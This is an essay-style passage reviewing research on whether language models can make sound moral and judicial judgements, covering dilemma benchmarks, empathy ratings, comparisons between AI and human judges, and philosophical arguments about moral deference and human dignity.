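Here θ is the model's view, from −1 to 1, m is how strongly the wording pulls its answer, and s is how gradually its choices change as its view changes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the course of action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. Changing the wording therefore shifts the endorsement rate by 46 percentage points in the hard case, where the model is undecided, and by 4 in the easy one.

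A model can look reliable because its examiners asked it easy questions. Models used for help with war or punishment should be tested on close cases, because those are where people need advice.

Huang also found a way to reduce the problem. Models described what they would do in their own words instead of picking from set answers, and a second model recorded which course they chose. The replies contained a clear choice 97.5% of the time, and two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The choices also correlated strongly with the ratings, typically at 0.87. So the models' judgements on these dilemmas are fairly stable, but forcing a yes or no answer can distort them.

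A stable view can still be bad, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) imply in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put similar scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and reported that the models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

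Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that his program had not shuffled the options properly. The option that spared more people and the option that spared pets each appeared as "Case 1" three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives and to favour pets over humans. The fixed order of options in Xu and colleagues' study may have created the same problem.

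Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and asked each question in 16 ways that should not change the answer, for example by swapping the two cases or calling them "(A)" and "(B)". The most consistent of the four models tested, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the scenarios. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%, and two older models for close to zero. But when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, the models answered accurately across the versions.

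Some of the instability that Oh and Demberg found is what one would expect from a model with acceptable values, so their conclusion that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas is too strong. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 70% of comparisons when the scenarios differed only in gender, but in 22% when they differed in the number of people and 16% when the choice was between humans and pets. If the prompt demands a one-word answer, a model with no preference between a man and a woman still has to name one, and something trivial may determine which. One model often replied that it could not choose. Oh and Demberg call this a good response in principle, but they had to discard such replies to calculate preferences.

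Indifference doesn't excuse all of the models' failures. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional material that had no bearing on the moral question. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that this could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer was fairly clear. Bail judges' files and cabinet briefings before a war contain a lot of such material.

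### Agreement with which people?

Researchers often measure agreement by correlation, which can hide large differences. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, and a model rates them as 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, even though the model rates each act as three times as wrong. That difference would matter if a court used the model to set sentences. According to Zhu and Lazar, a 2025 study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar problem with ChatGPT's moral judgements, which correlated highly with people's but still differed from them in stable and substantial ways.

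*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models and found that commercial models and larger open models made choices fairly close to people's, but that newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones.

How closely models match people also depends on whether people agree with one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas with those of many people. The models matched people well where most people agreed, but where opinion was divided, they failed to reproduce the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values. Someone seeking advice may find one considered answer more useful than a survey, but this narrowness could be a serious defect for a government. A minister who consulted a model on assisted dying might not learn how many citizens disagreed, or why.

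A model can also predict what people would do and recommend something else. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on whether to report a crime. Its 1,296 prompts varied how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The six models, most of them from 2025, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1. Each had to judge whether reporting was right, predict whether people would report the crime and state whether it would do so itself.

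The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with a median rate above 90% for each model. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was someone close to the witness. In one scenario, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. The model o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because justice should come before friendship, but predicted that most people would stay silent out of loyalty. When asked what they would do themselves, the models mostly gave the same answer as when asked what was right.

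It is consistent to say that people ought to report a friend and to predict that they won't, but *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats this gap as an inconsistency that could lead to insensitive advice. A harder question is whether loyalty is only a temptation or also a moral reason. Many people think they owe a brother something they do not owe a stranger, and a model whose answers always put fairness first favours one side of that dispute. Putting fairness first may be right for a judge but wrong for a sister deciding whether to report her brother to the police.

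The experiment is better evidence about models than about how they differ from people. Only four people checked the predictions, on 80 of the scenarios, and a model that says it would report its brother has no brother, so it does not face the loss a person would. The questions also asked for a yes or a no, so the answers may reflect the biases that Huang measured. However, a constant bias towards "yes" would not explain why the answers differed so much between questions about what is right and questions about what people do.

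### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

Even a model that matched people's answers perfectly might do so for the wrong reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is the ability to give morally appropriate answers, while moral competence also requires a model to give them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

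A model might condemn lying to one's wife only because texts that mention it usually condemn it. Its answers would be acceptable until someone asked about lying to keep a birthday party secret. A competent model would distinguish morally relevant details, such as the party, from irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week. It should therefore cope better with cases unlike those in its training data, and society's largest decisions often involve such cases.

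The roadmap identifies several obstacles to testing models for moral competence. The first is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. Another obstacle is that many moral and non-moral considerations interact, so testers have to vary them systematically. Moral views also differ between cultures, and a model used around the world cannot simply adopt one country's answers.

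In UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains some of the proposed remedies. One is for examiners to write unfamiliar cases that would mislead a model relying on resemblance to familiar ones, such as a case in which artificial insemination produces a very odd family tree. Others are to repeat each case with different wording and formats, and to change relevant and irrelevant details separately. May says that current systems are not morally competent, though future ones might be. But he also says that nobody yet has tests for this capacity, and without them the evidence gives more reason to doubt that current systems are competent than to deny it.

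A second language model can mark the answers, but it may not be competent to do so. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking whether a model identifies the same moral features when morally irrelevant details change. This works well when the changed detail is the day of the week, but it helps less when the detail is whether a burglar is a friend, because people disagree about whether friendship should matter and the test's designers have to decide that before they can mark the answer.

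Another approach is to grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, identifying the moral reasons they provide, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when more information is needed. They criticise most tests for giving the model a tidy story with the moral features already highlighted. A bail judge has to find those features herself, for example by noticing that a line about school pick-ups in the file means that a child depends on the defendant.

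MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, marks reasoning with rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 points for each dilemma, and an automated judge checks which of them a model's answer includes. Leading models covered only about 70%. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair, because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. So they asked the models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how much of the philosophers' content these contained:

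| Model | Essay | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

In a larger comparison of 11 models, the philosophers' rubrics also missed more than twice as many of the models' items as the models' rubrics missed of the philosophers'. In addition, 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that items should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier tests suggested.

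The results show that models can identify the considerations people find relevant, which counts against the version of premise 3 that says machines don't even know the standards. The evidence that they reason well is weaker, because language models did much of the marking and a longer list will usually include more of someone else's points. The table also shows that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote a more complete rubric than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If small, old models do about as well as the leading ones, listing considerations is probably too easy to reveal who reasons well.

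The essays separate strong models from weak ones much better, perhaps because a writer has to select and organise the points. *Position* (2026) argues that most evaluations neglect a related skill, working out what one's values require in a particular case. A judge who asked any of these seven models what to consider at a bail hearing would probably get a good list, which might well include the defendant's daughter. She would still have to decide whether the daughter's need for her father outweighs a one-in-five chance that he will miss his court date.

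## Does good moral judgement need empathy?

To weigh the daughter's need for her father, a judge has to understand what his absence would mean to her. That understanding is cognitive empathy. The judge could work out that the girl would be frightened without feeling any of her fear. Feeling it would be affective empathy. Compassion is concern for someone's welfare and a wish to help, and it doesn't require sharing their feelings. People can have one of these without the others. A con artist knows what his victim feels but has no compassion for her, and a nurse may want a screaming toddler to get better without feeling the toddler's terror.

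A decision-maker clearly needs some cognitive empathy, since nobody can weigh an interest they haven't noticed. The dispute is about whether they must also share other people's feelings. As Suttie (2016) recounts in *Do We Need More Empathic Judges*, President Obama said in 2009 that just decisions require empathy, which he described as "understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles". A judge could understand those hopes and struggles without identifying with them.

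### The argument from experience

According to King's E-Lab's *'Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off'*, the legitimacy of judges has rested on a belief that only living people can grasp the nuances of morality and empathy. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued for that belief in "Moral Zombies" (2021). A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. Véliz thinks algorithms are similar because they can do what a moral agent does but feel nothing. She argues that one must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. She also argues that something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance.

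But people often judge harms they have never suffered. Someone born unable to feel physical pain could still learn from others that a beating is a serious wrong. Véliz could answer that such a person can build on their experience of grief and fear, whereas a machine has no experience at all. If machines feel nothing, which most researchers assume but nobody can test directly, we have good reason to think they don't fully understand why pain is bad. We would need a further argument to show that they will therefore judge badly.

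Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related case against autonomous weapons in 2015. They argued that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot exercise it. They also argued that even a machine that always chose the right targets would not act for the right reasons. They compared such a machine to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the harm he does. Many people would object to sending him into battle even if his conduct were faultless.

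The point about rules has weakened since 2015, because language models learn from examples and nobody has to write the rules down. Better engineering does not resolve the point about reasons. But if the callous soldier would kill fewer civilians than a kind but frightened one, a commander who cared about civilians would have a strong reason to send the callous one. The soldier's missing motives are therefore at most one consideration among several.

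Robert Sparrow, in "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021), draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. "You should forgive him" carries weight when it comes from a woman who forgave her own son's killer, but a chatbot has no such life to give its words weight. Sparrow also argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in a similar situation. Both points fit private choices better than public ones. A sister wondering whether to report her brother has to live with her decision. A court, however, should try to reach the same outcome whichever judge hears the case, and the asylum figures show how unfair the results can be when it doesn't.

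### A judge who feels nothing

The functional reply to these arguments is that a judgement is good if it responds correctly to the interests of everyone it affects. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued similarly in 2004 that something without a mind can still do good or evil. On the functional view, we test a bail judge by seeing what changes her decision. The case for release should become stronger if the father is his daughter's only carer, and weaker if the girl's grandmother lives next door. A judge whose decisions respond to such facts in the right direction and by the right amount has taken the girl's interests into account, whatever the judge feels.

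A judge could follow the law perfectly and feel nothing for anyone who comes before her. Suppose the statute requires her to consider dependants. She notices a line about school pick-ups in a father's case, finds out that nobody else can look after his daughter, and releases him. A warm-hearted colleague would have made the same order, and it would be odd to call the decision a mistake because the judge felt nothing. The father might still think he was owed a judge who saw him as a fellow human being, but that is a claim about respect, which is discussed in the next section.

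The unfeeling judge is more likely to go wrong where the law leaves a gap. If the statute doesn't mention dependants, she has no legal reason to ask who collects the girl from school, and she doesn't care enough to ask anyway. This is a serious weakness, but she could overcome it without sharing anybody's feelings. Immanuel Kant described a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who still helps them out of duty. A judge like him would ask about the girl. She needs a commitment to other people's interests that goes beyond her instructions, which can come from duty as well as compassion.

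Research on psychopaths also suggests that people can reach ordinary moral verdicts with little affective empathy. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders and found that their answers were much like other people's. The offenders seemed to know right from wrong but not to care about it. So in people, a lack of feeling may impair conduct more than verdicts. A machine can act on its verdicts without caring, since engineers can connect its output to, for example, the lock on a cell door. But if it doesn't care, its training has to make it look for interests that nobody told it to consider. Tests that point out the moral features of a case cannot show whether it would look for those interests.

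### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

Feeling can also make judgement worse. In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played people an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. (The researchers had invented her, but the participants didn't know this.) They told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All the participants could then move her from a charity's waiting list into the group that would get help at once, which would make children with greater needs wait longer. About a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

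The psychologist Paul Bloom uses this experiment in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight because it shows one person vividly and hides everyone else. He thinks people should rely on compassion guided by reasoning instead of affective empathy. He accepts that cognitive empathy is useful, though as useful to a torturer as to a doctor.

Batson's result does not support all of this. His participants reported how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, so his "empathy" is close to what Bloom calls compassion. The experiment therefore counts against compassion for one person at least as much as against sharing that person's feelings. Participants had heard a recording of Sheri but not of the children ahead of her, who needed their concern too.

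A later study failed to reproduce the result of another experiment often cited against empathy. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about a thousand people in 2023, they found no such difference.

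People may also empathise more easily with those who resemble them. Suttie describes a sexual assault case in which the judge seemed to empathise more with the attacker than with the victim. The judge and the attacker were of the same race and gender and had gone to the same university. A single case is weak evidence, and nobody knows what the judge felt, but it shows why Obama's proposal worried people. A judge who relies on identifying with people's struggles will identify with some struggles more easily than others.

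Critics of Bloom, such as the psychologist Jamil Zaki, reply that people can direct their empathy. A judge who knows that she tends to sympathise with defendants like her own son can try to imagine the victim's position. This approach works well when a decision affects two people, but it is less help to a minister dividing a health budget, because she cannot imagine a million patients one by one and has to compare their needs in some other way.

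### Ratings of machine empathy

Machines can already write kind replies, though this doesn't show that they have empathy. *The Kindness Machine* reports four experiments, led by Dariya Ovsyannikova at the University of Toronto, in which 556 people compared replies to short accounts of good and bad personal experiences. They preferred ChatGPT's replies and rated them as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis responders and from people chosen for their skill at writing them. This held even when they knew which replies came from a machine. Ovsyannikova said in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* that AI doesn't get tired.

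In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues tested people who had described their own situation and received a reply, rather than outside evaluators. Lennon (2024) reports in *People Feel More 'Heard' Talking to AI than Untrained Humans* that some participants received false information about who had written the reply. This let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people believed had written them. The machine's messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a machine had written the message.

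Yin and colleagues also found that the machine was better than people at detecting the participants' emotions. This is better evidence of cognitive empathy than a rating of kindness, because participants could check the answer against what they had felt. But the people it outperformed had no training (USC, 2024). A follow-up study suggested that the machine also succeeded partly because it concentrated on emotional support and avoided too many practical suggestions, although a prisoner might prefer practical suggestions.

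In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Language models wrote all the replies that participants received, but the researchers attributed some of them to people. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mostly from replies that emphasised caring about the participant or sharing their feelings. So people discount a machine's affective empathy and compassion more than its understanding, which is reasonable if the machine doesn't feel or care.

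Rubin's finding is compatible with Ovsyannikova's. Suppose readers would give a machine's reply 6 points out of 7 and a person's reply 5 without knowing who wrote them, and the label "AI" lowers a rating by half a point. The machine's labelled reply would still score higher, 5.5 to 5, but the same words would score 6 under a human name. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, adds that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose to hear from a person rather than ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic.

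These ratings measure how a text affects its readers. A con artist who felt no empathy would score well on them, so they neither support nor refute a papal encyclical's claim that AI only simulates empathy. The experiments also tend to be brief and to involve minor problems. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) acknowledge that their studies of emotional support covered minor everyday problems, recruited American adults online and measured the effects immediately afterwards.

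Most importantly, the participants in these experiments did not have to compete for anything. A chatbot can reply kindly to Sheri and every other child on the waiting list, but a charity with one place can give it to only one of them. A chatbot's skill at writing kind replies is therefore little evidence that it would be good at deciding who should get the place.

### "Judge AI"

Experiments with court cases can test how feelings influence a choice. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The briefs focused on one simple point of law. Each judge received one of four versions, which varied whether the defendant was easy or hard to sympathise with, for legally irrelevant reasons, and whether a weak precedent (an earlier ruling with limited authority)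 supported or contradicted the lower court's decision.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools in an experiment that varied the precedent and the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more to the judges than the defendant's characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The students followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy for the defendant.

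In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had. They call this formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules strictly and ignores other considerations. They then tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Even when its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts, they treated them as legally irrelevant.

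In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this may be because models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges respond to sympathy but leave it out of their opinions, as they did in the war crimes experiment, a model trained on those opinions would learn the judges' stated reasons but not the influence of sympathy.

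### Which behaviour is the error?

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote their argument that human judges can depart from rules that would lead to morally or socially bad outcomes. In his lecture, Posner also asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided as students do, and students are not better judges than professionals.

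The comparison with students is a weak argument. Professionals can be better than students at most of their work but worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. Experienced clinicians often predicted less accurately than a formula, and nobody took a student's ability to apply the formula as proof that it was wrong.

The argument about bad outcomes is stronger, but it doesn't fit this experiment. The appeal was about a point of law, and the right answer should not change because one defendant is more sympathetic than another. Any injustice in the rule would have been an injustice to both men. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, describes a clearer example from experiments by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie. Judges had to decide whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counts as forging an identification document. Some read that the immigrant had come to find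 someone who had stolen from a drug cartel, and others read that he was trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His daughter's illness is a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it doesn't affect whether the act was forgery. Judges still interpreted the law more favourably for the father.

A judge who thinks the law unjust also has better options than bending it quietly. Norton, who sits on a bankruptcy court in Missouri, says she will "hold my nose and do it" if the law compels her to create a bad precedent. But she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge a higher court to reconsider. Other people can then see the disagreement and answer it. The judges in the war crimes experiment gave nobody that chance, perhaps because they were unaware of their own sympathy.

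Sympathy does not always sway judges. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. People can also reduce the bias. Katz asked 300 lay people and 339 legal practitioners to interpret unclear rules, for example whether leaving out containers of drinking water is "littering". In one version the water was for hikers and in the other for drug smugglers. Sympathy influenced lay people in all four of his cases and practitioners in two. It had less influence when he told participants to follow the plain meaning of the text instead of the lawmakers' intention or the best policy.

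Strictness can lead to errors when the law leaves room for discretion. If a bail statute uses the word "reasonable", the judge is supposed to consider the daughter, and dismissing her as legally irrelevant would be a misreading of the law. GPT-4o's behaviour was therefore right for the question in the war crimes appeal but would be wrong for many other questions.

### Newer models

Posner and his collaborators have since given GPT-5 the accident case that Klerman and Spamann used, in which the court must decide which state's law applies. According to the University of Chicago Law School, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. A "mistake" here means a departure from the law, which is a fair measure when the law is a precise rule. But under a loose standard, such as applying the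 law of the state most closely connected with the accident, two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and language models decide when rules conflict with fairness. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against the justice of the particular case. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but were still far more rigid than people.

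The models that Katz and Zamir tested could set the rules aside when someone told them to. This counts against *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the AI's architecture. The language model Claude wrote that summary of "Judge AI", and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. The models did badly, however, when they had to give each consideration some weight without an instruction that settled the matter, and that weighing is most of what a bail judge does. Whoever wrote such an instruction would make much of the decision in advance.

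Models that apply rules strictly can still be swayed by irrelevant influences. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5, and found an elevated "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to regard someone as a better person because they have suffered a wrong. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views and collected 432,000 decisions. A defendant's emotional appeal could lead to a harsher verdict, because jurors might take it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The political views assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

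A model can judge badly for reasons other than a lack of empathy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 on the written judgment, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Committee members remarked that such systems lack empathy and ethical responsibility. But Claude's answer also contradicted itself and cited legal provisions that do not exist, and empathy for the parties would not have corrected those errors.

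A judge without sympathy can still favour the side with the better lawyer. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment by Suttle and David Lillis using real appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying quality wrote the arguments, and the researchers assigned them to the two sides at random, so that no advocate had better cases on average. They then asked other models to decide, and repeated the procedure 24,000 times. All 20 of the models or set-ups that acted as judges favoured stronger advocates. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle points out that nobody has run the experiment on human judges, so we don't know whether they would do better. But a defendant who could afford only the weakest advocate would have good reason to fear these model judges, even if his likeability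 had no effect on their decisions.

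## What would be lost if a machine judged as well as a person?

Suppose engineers corrected all these faults and built a machine that answered both moral and factual questions correctly as often as the best human judge. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) quotes Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who ask whether there would be "anything left to worry about" if AI were free of bias. Any remaining reason to keep a decision with people would have to be something other than accuracy.

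### What makes a moral answer right?

Whether a machine could match the best judge depends on what makes a moral answer right. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On their view, slavery was wrong even in societies where almost everybody accepted it. If they're right, a machine could in principle discover moral truths that people have missed. But a language model learns mostly from what people write and how they rate its answers, so it isn't obvious how it could know more about morality than they do.

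One way a machine might judge as well as a person is by pooling many opinions. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Pooling removes random errors but leaves any bias that people share, so a model trained on the books of 1680 might have consistently defended slavery.

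A machine could improve its moral judgement by reasoning. In 1688 a small group of settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, argued that people who buy stolen men are no better than those who steal them. They applied a principle their neighbours already accepted to a case their neighbours had overlooked. Moral realism does not rule out a machine doing the same.

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A machine might be good at working out which principles people could reasonably reject. Both the machine and a human judge would be estimating, because nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement.

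Sometimes, however, a person's actual agreement matters. Suppose a machine predicts with 99% accuracy whether a patient would consent to an operation. A surgeon who relied on the prediction instead of asking her would still wrong her, even if she would have said yes. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using such a predictor for patients who can't be asked because they are too ill to decide. Neither a machine nor a human judge can give consent on a patient's behalf, so the need for consent is a reason to ask the people affected by a decision, but only sometimes a reason to prefer a human decision-maker.

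Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. On this view, whether a machine judges as well as a person depends on whose standards count. A machine might apply Danish standards better than any Dane and still be wrong by Iranian ones. Relativism doesn't support premise 3 either, because the claim that "people grasp morality" must also refer to some particular people's morality. If each person's own standards settle what is right for them, the idea of a best human judge makes no sense.

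According to another view, expressivism, calling something wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval. If a machine has no attitudes, then on this view it would not be making moral judgements, however well its words matched ours. This raises again the question of whether judgement needs feeling, but it doesn't show that anyone would be worse off if a court followed the machine's output.

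### Taking a machine's word for it

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim on someone's word without seeing the reasons for it. An example is giving up meat because a reliable friend said that eating it was wrong, with no idea why. That would be stranger than taking an umbrella because rain is forecast, which most people do without knowing any meteorology. Learning from a scientist that pigs feel pain is different, because people can draw their own moral conclusion from that fact.

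The philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out this contrast in 2009. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and relying on those people should be as ordinary as relying on a forecaster. Yet relying on them seems odd, and this is a puzzle for moral realists in particular.

Part of the explanation is that we can check forecasters against the weather but have no similar way to check moral advice, so it is hard to know whom to trust. But many people would still feel uneasy about giving up meat just because a machine said they should, even if they knew it was as reliable as the best judge, as we are assuming here.

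Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, offered another explanation in 2009. In her example, Eleanor accepts from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong, without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Hills argues that we need this understanding to justify ourselves to other people and to act for the right reasons. Hills does not object to advice, as long as the person who receives it thinks it through.

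For a judge, the need to justify the decision matters more. A judge who knows only that a reliable machine recommended jail can't tell the father why his daughter's needs did not outweigh the risk. The judge could ask the machine for its reasons and check them. If she understands and accepts them, she is taking advice, which Hills allows. But she can't justify the decision this way if the machine is right for reasons she can't follow.

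David Enoch defended deference in such cases in 2014. His example is someone who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and later realises that they were wrong, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. Enoch argues that this person should defer to his friend when the next war comes. If he relies on his own judgement, he exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged so that he can reach the answer himself. Similarly, if a judge would get 800 of 1,000 cases right alone and 900 right by following a machine, deciding alone would leave 100 more people with the wrong decision.

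I think Enoch's argument is stronger when the stakes for others are high, but only if the decision-maker has good evidence that the adviser is more reliable.

The person in Enoch's example has such evidence, because he later changes his own mind. A court could look for the same kind of evidence by asking judges to reconsider cases years later, without reminding them how they had ruled. If the machine's original recommendations matched these later views better than the judges' original rulings did, the judges would have a reason to defer to it. The test works only while some judges can still think such cases through for themselves.

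### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

Hills and Enoch focus mainly on the person who defers. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the person the decision is about also loses something. She holds that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her examples are people whose roles already give them duties to each other, such as a doctor and a patient, a judge and a defendant, or fellow citizens.

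Her argument starts from recognition respect, which means treating someone as a moral equal simply because they are a person. In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished it from the respect people earn through their character or achievements. A judge may think a burglar is a bad man and still owe him recognition respect.

According to Susienka, this duty requires more than a correct verdict. When a court sends a man to prison for life, somebody has to endorse that judgement for him in particular, understand what it will mean for his life and face the consequences. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A machine can propose the sentence, but she argues that it can't take responsibility for imposing it, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. An official who only reads out the machine's answer does not bear the weight either.

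Susienka argues that an unbiased machine would treat all defendants the same, but none of them would have the experience of a judge recognising them as a person of equal worth. She also objects to machines basing their decisions on statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, rather than a report about people who resemble her in a few ways, such as living in the same area.

That objection is weaker than the rest of her argument. She claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient has an excellent reason to refuse an operation with a 90% death rate. Human judges also rely on resemblance when they treat a first-time burglar with a steady job as a good risk. A machine that judged as well as the best judge would notice anything unusual about the defendant.

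The other half of Susienka's argument is about the people who hand over their decisions. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy declines when people stop feeling "effective responsibility" for their society. She also draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argued that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should obey it. Suppose the law requires a judge to send a teenager to prison for ten years for carrying a parcel of drugs. Having to impose that sentence may convince the judge that the law is unjust, and she can say so publicly. If a machine applied the law as correctly as she did, there might be no official who has to confront what the law does to people.

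Susienka offers little direct evidence that relying on machines erodes moral agency. The closest evidence concerns technical skill. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find a certain kind of growth during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and spotting a growth is not a moral skill. Still, the result makes it plausible that judges who stopped weighing hard cases would get worse at it.

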